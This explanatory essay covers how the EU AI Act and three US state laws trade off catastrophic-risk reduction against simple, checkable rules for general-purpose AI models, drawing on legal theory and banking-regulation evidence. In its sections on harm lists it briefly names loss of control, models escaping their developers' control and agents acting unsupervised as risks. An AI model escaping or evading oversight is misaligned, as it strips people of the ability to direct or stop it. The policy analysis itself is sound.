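# Balancing systemic-risk mitigation and regulatory simplicity in rules for general-purpose AI models

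## What general-purpose AI rules regulate and what makes a rule simple

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. The term "foundation model" means much the same thing. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) passed laws on these models, especially the most powerful ones. Lawmakers want to prevent harm on a very large scale, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, but they also want rules that companies can follow and officials can check. Improving a rule on one of these aims often weakens it on the other, so much of the argument over GPAI models is about how to balance the two.

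### One model inside thousands of products

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed definition. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition covers models however they reach the market, whether by free download or paid subscription, but excludes those still in research or prototyping until they are placed on the market. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) more briefly defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. New York and Illinois reused that definition word for word.

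Neither definition contains a number. Deciding whether a model has "significant generality" takes judgement, though the decision is not hard for the models that worry lawmakers most.

The AI Act also distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is the product people use, much as an engine is distinct from a car. The company that trains a model or puts it on the market is its developer, which EU law calls the "provider". A company that builds the model into a product is a downstream provider. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

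The distinction matters because ordinary product-safety law starts from what a product is for. A manufacturer names the intended use, looks for the hazards of that use and of any misuse it can reasonably foresee, shows that the product meets the requirements, and then sells it. The AI Act, which the Commission first proposed in 2021, follows this pattern for AI systems. It defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider has in mind, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. So software that sorts job applications is high-risk, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains, while a spam filter is not, even if the two share much of their code.

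This works as long as the maker knows what the product is for. But a recruitment firm might build a GPAI model into a CV sorter, while a bank uses the same model for credit scoring and a games studio uses it for characters' dialogue. The developer can't list all the purposes in advance, since many will come later from companies it has never heard of. The recruitment firm knows its own purpose, but it hasn't seen the training data and may be unable to alter the model. A flaw in the model can appear in all three products at once. Some dangers also don't depend on the product. A model that can give expert help with a pathogen has that ability even if a customer bought it to sort CVs.

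EU lawmakers ran into this problem while drafting the Act, when ChatGPT and its rivals became popular but did not fit the draft's categories. They therefore added a separate layer of duties for the model itself. Both layers can apply to a single product. According to the European Commission's guidance on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), an agent in the high-risk class must be safe for its "intended usage", while the developer of the underlying model has duties of its own.

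### Systemic risk and training compute

The heaviest of those model-level duties depend on the definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3(65), which sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the firms that build on the model to the people who use their products.

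Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced GPAI models. This measure is relative, so on a literal reading, a model could meet it on the day of its release and fall short two years later without being changed. Harm that any weak model could do just as well, such as generating crude spam, also does not look like systemic risk under this definition, however much of it there is.

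The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, uses "systemic risk" differently from the AI Act. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the systemic ones are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. It puts biological attacks and cyberattacks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. A biological attack would still fit the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, because it clearly threatens "public health" and "public security". The two documents therefore differ mostly in how they classify the dangers, though only the AI Act's definition has legal consequences. The American state laws instead use "catastrophic risk", which they tie to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than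 $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

None of this comes with a measuring instrument. Lawmakers therefore lean on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure, and the usual one is training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while a developer trains the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers that the computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which is a speed and not a total.)

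The Act's figure of 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations. A person doing one every second since the Big Bang would have completed roughly 4 × 10^17 by now. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about twelve days to complete all 10^25.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and so belongs in the systemic-risk class, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The Commission can also decide to put a model in that class. The three states set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and count compute from later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory paragraph before the binding text), on the same site, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Whether training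 compute is such a predictor is contested.

### Three questions about simplicity

Regulatory simplicity can mean at least three things: that a developer can tell whether the law applies to it, that the developer can tell what it has to do, and that an outsider can check whether it has done it. A law can do well on one of these and badly on another, as SB 53 does.

SB 53 puts its main duties on a "large frontier developer", which is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. To tell whether it is covered, a company needs its revenue, which it already has, and its training compute, which it should be able to work out. By contrast, under the AI Act's "match or exceed" test, a developer without the 10^25 FLOP presumption would have to know a fair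 amount about its rivals' models before it could classify its own.

The developer's resulting duties are only partly clear. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with seven basic items, including the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Most of these take little expertise to fill in. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, its own document on how it will assess and reduce severe risks, and describe there how it "approaches" ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become capable enough to be dangerous. It must write something on that subject, but it is unclear what would be good enough. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of that state's amended law, requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects, which presumably means a longer document, though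 how much longer is unclear.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework on its website. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether the company follows it, because the relevant information is inside the company. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and they send their summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to a state office confidentially.

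None of the three questions is about how strict a rule is, and a ban can be both very simple and very strict. The AI Act forbids companies to scrape the internet or CCTV footage indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases, and a company needs no risk assessment to work out what that means for its plans. The maximum fine for breaking one of the Act's bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Even bans attract some commentary, though. The Commission has issued guidelines on them and counts nine, while *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide to the amended Act, counts this year's addition as two separate bans. A light duty, in turn, can still be vague. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 called it a "very light-touch approach", which describes only the weight of the duties.

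Length is not a good guide either, because a short law can leave its detail to somebody else:

- **Guidance.** The AI Act's GPAI chapter left open exactly who owes which duties. The Commission filled the gap with guidelines on 18 July 2025, which appear in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* among five such sets, one of them still a draft. A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet the Act, had come out eight days earlier.
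- **Companies.** Under SB 53 the developer writes its own framework, and the law then obliges it to comply with what it wrote.
- **Auditors.** The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires an independent auditor to report whether a developer has "substantially complied". The Act does not define "substantially", so the first person to decide what it means will be the auditor.

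In each case, leaving out detail makes the statute shorter, but a developer still has to find that detail elsewhere or write it.

### Four laws, as they stand in December 2026

All four laws have been enacted, but only two bind developers so far. The AI Act's GPAI duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm Cooley gives 27 July as the date it entered into force. The Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it rolled back nothing already in force, so the GPAI duties continued to apply. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

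Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it, then signed the changes on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's official statute page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and its duties take effect in stages.

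| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Trigger for the main duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | GPAI duties apply since 2 August 2025 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same, but "in detail" |
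| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; registration from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly independent audit |

A trigger is the test for whether a model or company falls under a set of duties, and the table shows only the trigger for the heaviest set. The AI Act also has lighter duties for GPAI models in general, such as a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The states have lighter duties for developers that exceed the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold. These smaller companies must publish the basic transparency report, and they must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

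### Who has to act on these rules

Lawmakers tend to want simple rules to have wording they can defend. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's memorandum on signing the first RAISE Act, in which she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature called for "standardized, and objective reporting" and for sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it might then have to legislate again.

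Regulators have to apply the rules with the staff they have. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the Commission, does this work. New York assigned it to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, and Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the first full-time appointment in September, a little over three months before the law takes effect. The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). For a small office, a simple rule is one that produces a few standard documents that a handful of people can read and compare. Illinois goes a little further by requiring developers' risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

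Developers want to know which rules will apply to them before they commit to an expensive training run, and they want to avoid repeating the same work for different governments. Accounts differ on how much duplication there is. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), on the same statute, finds three states using "the same core regulatory template". Both descriptions are fair, because the definitions match almost word for word but the deadlines, the regulators and the audit duty differ. All three states allow some reuse, since a developer can include its transparency report in the technical document it already publishes with a new model.

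Firms that build on other companies' models far outnumber the developers and are much less likely to have a specialist lawyer. They need enough information about the model to meet their own duties, and the AI Act requires developers to give them technical documentation for that purpose. They also need to know whether adapting a model could make them its legal developer. The largest AI companies can be fairly sure that these laws apply to them, but for a firm of thirty people that has fine-tuned somebody else's model, a clear answer on whether it is covered may matter more than anything else in the statute.

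## Why simple rules and risk reduction conflict

A numerical limit tells a firm of thirty people clearly whether a rule covers its model, but it may cover a model that could never hurt anyone and miss one that could. Lawyers and economists studied this problem long before there were AI models to regulate, and most of their findings concern pilots, polluters and banks.

### Three ways to ground a pilot

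In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the law professor Colin Diver named three qualities that a rule-writer wants. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone concerned accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without much trouble, and congruent if applying it produces the results the rule-writer wanted.

Diver's example is a rule for retiring airline pilots. Suppose the aim is for pilots to stop flying once the accidents they might cause would cost society more, on average, than finding and training replacements. One version bars anyone from piloting a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday, as American rules did at the time. Another bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". A third uses tables to disqualify pilots with particular combinations of age, experience, hours flown, blood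 pressure, eyesight and other factors.

The age limit is the most transparent because a pilot's age is easy to establish, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some continue who shouldn't. The wording about unreasonable risk seems closest to the rule's aim, but two inspectors could interpret it very differently. The tables are objective and perhaps accurate, but they take considerable work to use. The AI Act mixes these approaches. Its "match or exceed" test resembles the wording about unreasonable risk, while its 10^25 FLOP presumption resembles the age limit.

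Combining the versions doesn't solve the problem. If the age limit has an exception for fit sixty-year-olds, somebody has to define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a requirement to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying a plane. Any more accurate definition would need the tables again.

Diver chooses between versions of a rule by adding up the harm from noncompliance, the errors from covering too much or too little, the expense of writing the rule, and the expense of applying it. Precise wording usually costs more to write, because the agency has to gather information and because people who could all agree on "unreasonable" now have to agree on a number. It usually costs less to apply, because fewer cases end in a dispute. Its effect on errors is harder to predict. A vague rule may match its aim on paper and still go wrong when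 people misread it, so making it precise can replace readers' mistakes with the drafter's.

Which of these costs matters most depends on the field. Diver expects clear, simple wording for offences that are easy to hide, such as overfishing, and for agencies with crowded caseloads. He expects flexible or intricate formulas where a wrong classification has serious consequences. Legislatures tend to prefer vague wording in any field because members with different values can agree on it.

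GPAI models have most of these features at once. Missing a dangerous model could be extremely harmful, which is a reason to use a complex test. But much of what a developer does is hidden from outsiders, and the offices in charge are small, which are reasons to use a simple one. Diver's framework doesn't determine which reasons should prevail, and Diver warns that generalisations about the best level of precision are "inherently suspect".

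### Deciding before or after the event

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, in this narrower sense, fixes in advance what people must do, for example by listing the tests a developer has to run. A standard states a goal, such as "appropriate" testing, and leaves somebody to decide later what that required in a particular case.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the official or judge who assesses them afterwards. The extra cost of a rule comes once and the extra cost of a standard recurs with every case, so the better choice depends largely on the number of cases. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an agency would spend €10 million more to work out a rule than to state a standard, and that the rule would save €500,000 in legal and expert advice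 each time somebody applied it. The rule would be cheaper overall only if it were applied more than 20 times.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is before they act. A standard gets much of its content only after they have acted.

Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how simple a law is. A rule can be crude, like the age limit, or elaborate, like the medical tables. An official can likewise apply a standard crudely, by looking at one or two facts, or after a long inquiry. People who complain that rules cover too much or too little are often comparing a crude rule with a carefully applied standard, so part of the difference comes from the care. In a later paper, *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, Kaplow (1995) noted that complex rules can control behaviour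 better because they separate acts with different consequences, but that some people will decide that learning them isn't worth the expense, and for those people the extra precision achieves nothing.

Applied to GPAI models, the frequency argument supports different approaches for different companies. Few developers train the most powerful models, and they release them infrequently, so a standard that an expert regulator interprets case by case could be cheaper. Far more firms adapt other people's models, and the question of whether they have become the legal developer comes up repeatedly, so it makes sense to settle it once. The argument about behaviour complicates the case for a standard for the most powerful models. If a court explains what "appropriate" testing meant only after a catastrophe, its ruling may help the next developer but comes too late to prevent the harm.

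### A worked example

In a hypothetical country, 5 of 100 GPAI models are dangerous. Compliance costs developers €2 million for each model the law covers, and a detailed test of whether a model is dangerous costs €1 million.

Lawmakers could use a simple trigger that costs nothing to apply. It covers 4 of the dangerous models and 20 harmless ones, so compliance costs 24 × €2 million, or €48 million. It misses one dangerous model. X is the part of that model's expected harm that compliance would have prevented, where expected harm is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage.

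Or they could test every model, which would cost €100 million. The tests would identify all 5 dangerous models but also wrongly flag 5 harmless ones. Compliance for those ten would cost another €20 million, bringing the total to €120 million.

They could also combine the two, as some proposals do, and test only the 24 models that the trigger flags. The tests cost €24 million and clear nearly all of the harmless models, which leaves about 5 models to comply at a cost of €10 million. The total is about €34 million, again plus X, because nobody tests the model that the trigger missed.

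| Design | Models covered | Total cost | If X is €10m | If X is €1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 4 dangerous, 20 harmless | €48m + X | €58m | €1,048m |
| Trigger, then test | 4 dangerous, about 1 harmless | about €34m + X | €44m | €1,034m |
| Test all 100 | 5 dangerous, 5 harmless | €120m | €120m | €120m |

Under the simple trigger, €40 million of the €48 million is spent on models that pose no danger. Testing every model still costs more than the trigger alone unless X is above €72 million, and more than the combined design unless X is above €86 million. The combined design costs €14 million less than the trigger alone whatever X is, but the saving depends on the price of a test. If a test cost more than about €1.6 million, it would be cheaper to make all 24 flagged models comply without testing them.

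The ranking becomes unstable when the harm could be catastrophic. If the missed model could do €1 billion of preventable damage, X passes €86 million once the chance of disaster reaches 8.6%. If the damage could be €100 billion, X passes that amount once the chance reaches just under one in 1,000. The choice of design then depends on whether the chance is closer to one in 500 or one in 5,000, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

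When X is unknown, lawmakers can compare the worst mistakes they could make. Testing every model wastes at most €86 million. The loss from missing a dangerous model has no such ceiling, so a cautious lawmaker would test every model. But this reasoning needs a limit, because it would justify testing every model even if each test cost €100 million.

It also assumes that the detailed test works. Suppose the test misses one dangerous model in five, and each missed model causes expected harm of X. Testing all 100 models then finds only 4 dangerous ones, the same number as the simple trigger, and costs €70 million more. The combined design also gets worse, because the test will sometimes clear a dangerous model that the trigger had caught. Once X is above roughly €20 million, the trigger alone is better than both testing every model and the combined design. Above about €152 million, the cheapest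 choice is one of the simplest possible rules, which is to cover all 100 models without testing any, at a cost of €200 million. Catastrophic harm is therefore always a reason to cover more models, but it is a reason for a more precise rule only if the test is accurate enough.

### The dog and the frisbee

The best-known evidence on whether precise tests work well comes from banking. Regulators require banks to have capital, roughly the owners' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standards for how much capital banks need.

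*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech given by two Bank of England officials at a conference in Jackson Hole in August 2012, argued that the Basel capital standards for banks had become far too complicated. The title refers to a dog that catches a frisbee without any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays about the same. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, was 30 pages long. It had five risk weights, and a bank could work out its capital ratio with pen and paper. Basel II, in 2004, was 347 pages long and let banks use their own models of credit risk. Basel III, agreed in 2010 after the financial crisis, was 616 pages long. Over the same period, the number of calculations at a large bank rose from single figures to several million.

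The speech compared two measures of capital. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets and treats every asset alike. The risk-weighted ratio first scales each asset by how risky it seems. An imaginary bank with €100 billion of assets and €4 billion of capital has a leverage ratio of 4%. If half the assets are government bonds with a weight of zero and half are mortgages with a weight of 50%, its risk-weighted assets are €25 billion and its risk-weighted ratio is 16%. If the bank's own model then cuts the mortgage weight to 25%, the ratio doubles to 32%, even though the bank has the same assets and capital.

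Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them failed, meaning they went into resolution (an officially managed failure) or needed government intervention. The failed banks' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant gap. An even simpler measure, the market value of a bank's shares relative to its unweighted assets, had about ten times the explanatory power of the risk-weighted ratio.

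The result reversed for ordinary American banks. Of 8,500 mostly small banks, 442 had gone into receivership since 2007. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure in this group, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros offered two explanations. American banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio would pick up. Or risk may be easier to measure at a small regional bank.

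They then used the same banks to test how much data a complex method needs. Supervisors often judge a bank on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They fitted a five-indicator model to a random sample of 100 banks, used it to predict failures among thousands of others, and repeated this 10,000 times. The model did worse than any one of its indicators alone, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With samples of 1,000 banks, it beat that assumption but still did worse than liquidity alone.

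### Why more detail can make predictions worse

A checklist based on only a few past failures can include coincidences, a problem statisticians call overfitting. An inspector who has seen three banks fail might notice that all three had recently changed their computer system, opened a branch abroad and appointed a chairman over seventy. A checklist with all three items would match all three failures, but some of the items are probably coincidences, and three cases are too few to show which. A longer checklist would include more coincidences. With three thousand failures, the inspector could rule most of them out.

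Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, use a standard formula for this:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method is off on average, variance is how much its answer varies from one sample of data to another, and noise is the error that no method can remove. A simple rule tends to have more bias because it ignores information, while a complex one tends to have more variance because it has more numbers to estimate. Leaving noise aside, total error is bias squared plus variance. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, for a total of 10, and a complex rule has a bias of 1 and a variance of 20, for a total of 21. The simple rule is more accurate in this case, but if ten times as much data cuts the complex rule's variance to 2, its total falls to 3 and it becomes the more accurate of the two.

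Ten times as much data may not exist. Haldane and Madouros simulated price movements from a known equation and tested how well various models could forecast them. With less than about two years of daily data, a simpler model forecast better than the equation that had generated the prices, because there was too little data to estimate all of that equation's parameters. The true equation needed more than 400 years of data to outperform the simpler model. That figure applies only to the simulated market, but it shows that collecting enough data for a complex model can take a very long time.

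### Simple measures and hidden risk

The standard objection to a simple measure is that people will game it. A leverage ratio of 4%, for example, doesn't distinguish a bank that owns government bonds from one that has lent everything to property speculators. If a bank must hold the same capital against either asset, it has a reason to pick the riskier one, which usually pays more. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

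The Basel Committee's *The regulatory framework* (2013), a discussion paper on balancing risk sensitivity, simplicity and comparability, describes a similar response to the 30-page agreement, the first Basel rules. Banks repackaged loans as securities and moved risks off their balance sheets or into a part of the books with lower requirements. The rules grew partly because regulators kept closing such gaps. The Committee also thought compliance staff on both sides had contributed by asking for ever more detailed answers about where the boundaries lay.

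The Committee accepted that the resulting complexity had drawbacks: a bank's directors might not understand their own capital calculations, specialist units could search the rules for loopholes, and checking the models took up the time of a small pool of expert supervisors. Banks could also distort models they ran themselves. But the Committee warned that overly simple requirements "may hide risks or create adverse incentives". It wanted to keep the risk-weighted ratio central, with the leverage ratio as a backstop.

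This is close to the speech's own position. Haldane and Madouros conceded the point about Goodhart's law and suggested putting the two ratios on a more equal footing. They also thought the 3% leverage limit in Basel III was too low, since guarding the largest banks against failure in the crisis would have taken more than 7%. They wanted fewer but much more experienced supervisors, with more room for judgement. They were not arguing for lighter regulation, but a month later Rehm reported in *U.K.'s Haldane*, an American Banker column, that the speech had been widely misunderstood and that a *Wall Street Journal* editorial had used it to argue against hiring more bank examiners.

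Later tests mostly support using a few simple measures together. Aikman and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2014, found that simple indicators such as leverage often predicted the failure of large banks better than complex ones. They also found that "fast-and-frugal" trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions, did about as well as standard statistical models that used more information. They concluded that simple approaches can "usefully complement" complex ones.

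Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) studied 76 large banks. For each measure, they looked for the limit that would have flagged a given share of the banks that later failed while flagging as few survivors as possible. The leverage ratio was the best single measure. When the aim was to catch less than 80% of the failures, it did as well as a set of three measures (leverage, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding). Above 80%, the set of three did better and allowed less strict limits. To catch 85% of failures, a regulator would have needed a leverage limit of 5% if it used leverage alone, but only 4.15% if it also used the other two measures.

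That study also has the most direct evidence on gaming. The risk-weighted ratio, which regulators in most countries relied on before the crisis, was the worst of the three predictors overall. But in North America, where regulators had already limited leverage, it predicted failure better than leverage did. Buckmann and colleagues say this fits Goodhart's law, though the regions may have differed in other ways. It also weakens the 2012 speech's comparison a little, because the speech compared a measure that few regulators had yet used with one that banks had spent years learning to manage.

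These studies aren't fully independent. The speech drew on early results from Gerd Gigerenzer and Sujit Kapadia, who both co-wrote the Aikman paper, and Kapadia also worked on the 76-bank study. All the studies rely on evidence from the same crisis. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the predictive power of the capital ratios varied by type of bank, which fits the reversal among the small American banks.

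Bank regulators are still arguing about this. Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, sees the final version of Basel III as a move back towards simplicity, yet the European Central Bank published 17 more recommendations for simplifying its rules in December 2025. Whether a rule is redundant depends on which other rules are in force. *Simplifying Basel III* (Casellina, Castrén and colleagues, 2026) recommends mapping how the requirements interact before removing any of them. It shows mathematically that normally only one of the two capital requirements, and one of the two liquidity requirements, can constrain a bank at a time. Among 87 large European banks, moderately tightening one liquidity requirement would make the other, the stable-funding rule, redundant. The stable-funding rule was one of the three measures selected in the 76-bank study, which lacked the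 data to include the other liquidity requirement.

After Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse failed in 2023, the Basel Committee concluded that rules alone could not identify the main risks to a bank, and that supervisors also had to use their judgement.

### What carries over to AI models

Training compute is only partly comparable to the leverage ratio in banking, a crude measure that can work better than a more sophisticated one.

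The overfitting argument applies well to GPAI models. In the banking studies, complex methods struggled even with dozens or hundreds of failures to learn from. There is no comparable record of which GPAI models caused large-scale harm and which did not, so a formula that combined fifteen features of a model into a danger score would have almost no data to fit its weights to. Aikman and colleagues say that it is hard to assign probabilities to financial crises because rare, high-impact events have few precedents and poorly understood causes. This applies at least as strongly to a biological attack planned with a model's help.

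But the same shortage is also a problem for the simple proxy. Researchers could work out that a leverage limit of about 4%, rather than 3%, would have given the best balance between missed failures and false alarms, because they knew which banks had failed. Nobody can run that calculation for a limit on compute. Simplicity protects a rule against fitting coincidences, but it doesn't help regulators choose a threshold, and a badly chosen threshold can miss most of the danger or cover mostly harmless models. The banking evidence supports a particular simple measure that people had checked against outcomes, not simple measures in general.

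More capital directly makes a bank safer because it absorbs losses, so even a badly chosen capital requirement provides some protection. A compute threshold, by contrast, only determines which models are subject to further duties. If it is badly chosen, those duties fall on the wrong developers and provide no protection against a dangerous model below the threshold.

The finding about high hit rates may be the most useful lesson for AI. A lawmaker who worries about catastrophes will want to catch nearly all the dangerous models, even if that means more false alarms, and at high hit rates several simple measures together beat the best single one. Three measures of AI models might not do equally well, since each would need checking against outcomes too.

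### Harms that are not on the list

All of these approaches assume that lawmakers know roughly which harms they want to prevent. Paz (2025) rejects that assumption in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a white paper from the National University of Tucumán in Argentina. Most AI regulation lists possible harms, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, and attaches duties to match. Paz argues that this works for systems that are merely complicated, where engineers can predict the whole by studying the parts separately, but fails for complex adaptive systems, in which people and organisations keep reacting to one another and to the rules.

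Parts can cause harm by interacting even when nothing is wrong with any one of them. Suppose a model ranks job applicants slightly oddly. This hardly matters in one firm's software, but if most large employers in a city use products built on that model, the same people could be turned away by all of them. Assessing the model or any one product might not reveal this. Companies also adapt to whatever categories the law creates. They can split a product into parts that each fall below a limit, shift a risk to their customers, or move an activity somewhere with less supervision. The regulated harm then appears to fall while a similar harm grows elsewhere.

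Paz concludes that finer categories and better data won't fix the problem. Paz recommends that regulators instead treat each rule as an intervention whose effects they can't fully predict, map how the actors and their incentives connect, test policies in simulations, and revise them as they learn.

The point about interactions is a difficulty for the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm. A developer may not be able to foresee an effect that emerges only after thousands of firms have adopted its model. But the argument is weaker for some dangers than for others. Lawmakers can already list help with making a pathogen as a risk, and the possibility of other, unforeseen risks is no reason to leave it off. Adaptation is also a problem for every kind of rule, since a company can design around a broad category as well as a narrow one.

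Paz starts from nearly the same premise as Haldane and Madouros's 2012 speech, that the system is too complex to predict, but draws the opposite lesson. Haldane and Madouros want a few sturdy rules that don't depend on good predictions, while Paz wants regulators to keep watching and adjusting. Paz's approach might catch harms that a fixed rule would miss, but it takes a large, skilled staff, and simulations of an entire industry's behavior have to be fitted to scarce data like any other complex model. It would also be hard on the thirty-person firm, which can cope with a limit that changes every two years but not with one that is always under revision.

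## Deciding which harms and activities to cover

Rules for pilots and banks start from easily recognised harms, such as plane crashes and bank failures. With GPAI models, lawmakers first have to decide which harms count, and the AI Act, its Code of Practice and California's SB 53 each cover a different set. Lawmakers also have to decide when the rules start to apply, which could be during training, when the company's own staff begin to use the model, or when it goes on sale.

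### Three lists of harms

The AI Act has the broadest wording. Its definition of systemic risk, on the European Commission's site, goes beyond health and security to "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", which covers nearly any serious harm. But the definition also has conditions on advanced capabilities and spread at scale, which exclude harm that weaker models could do just as well.

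The Code of Practice is more specific. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that a developer following the Code must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to deceive large numbers of people

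These four are a minimum, because the developer must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's longer list includes major accidents and harm to democratic processes, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation. Discrimination, mass unemployment and the concentration of power are not among the four, so whether a developer studies them depends largely on what it finds in its search for other risks.

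SB 53 sets its harm threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk of such an incident must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the harm. The incident must also happen in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could commit a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, while no person was properly supervising it. Or it could escape the control of the company that made it or the person using it.

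These numbers make SB 53 look more exact than it is. They apply to each incident separately, so ten incidents with 40 deaths each would not count, even though a single incident with 51 serious injuries would. A developer also has to judge whether the chance of such an incident is "material", and the law doesn't set a numerical threshold for that.

The table applies the three texts to invented cases, all involving a model with the most advanced capabilities. The answers are interpretations of the wording, not official rulings.

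| Case | AI Act | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model guides a novice towards a pathogen that could kill thousands | Covered | One of the four | Covered |
| A model sends voters personalised lies before an election | Covered | One of the four | Not covered |
| An agent breaks into one company and does $2 million of damage | Covered if it could happen at scale | One of the four | Only if it points to a much larger risk |
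| Products built on one model reject the same job applicants across a city | Probably covered, under fundamental rights | Only if the developer identifies it | Not covered |
| A company uses its models to take over a whole industry | Arguable, under "society as a whole" | Only if the developer identifies it | Not covered |

### A short list or a broad one

A developer can test for some of the harms on a short list before releasing a model. It can ask the model about laboratory methods, or see whether it can break into a copy of a company network, and compare the results with those of human experts. No similar test would show whether a model will weaken democracy, because that depends on what millions of people do with it over several years. With a short list, the developer also knows in advance which specialists to hire, and a small regulator can focus on the outcomes that would be worst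 and hardest to reverse.

Some harms are difficult to test for even when the rules cover them. Testers can see whether an agent has broken into a network, but whether manipulation works depends on how people respond, and a model that stays under control in a thousand tests might not in the next one.

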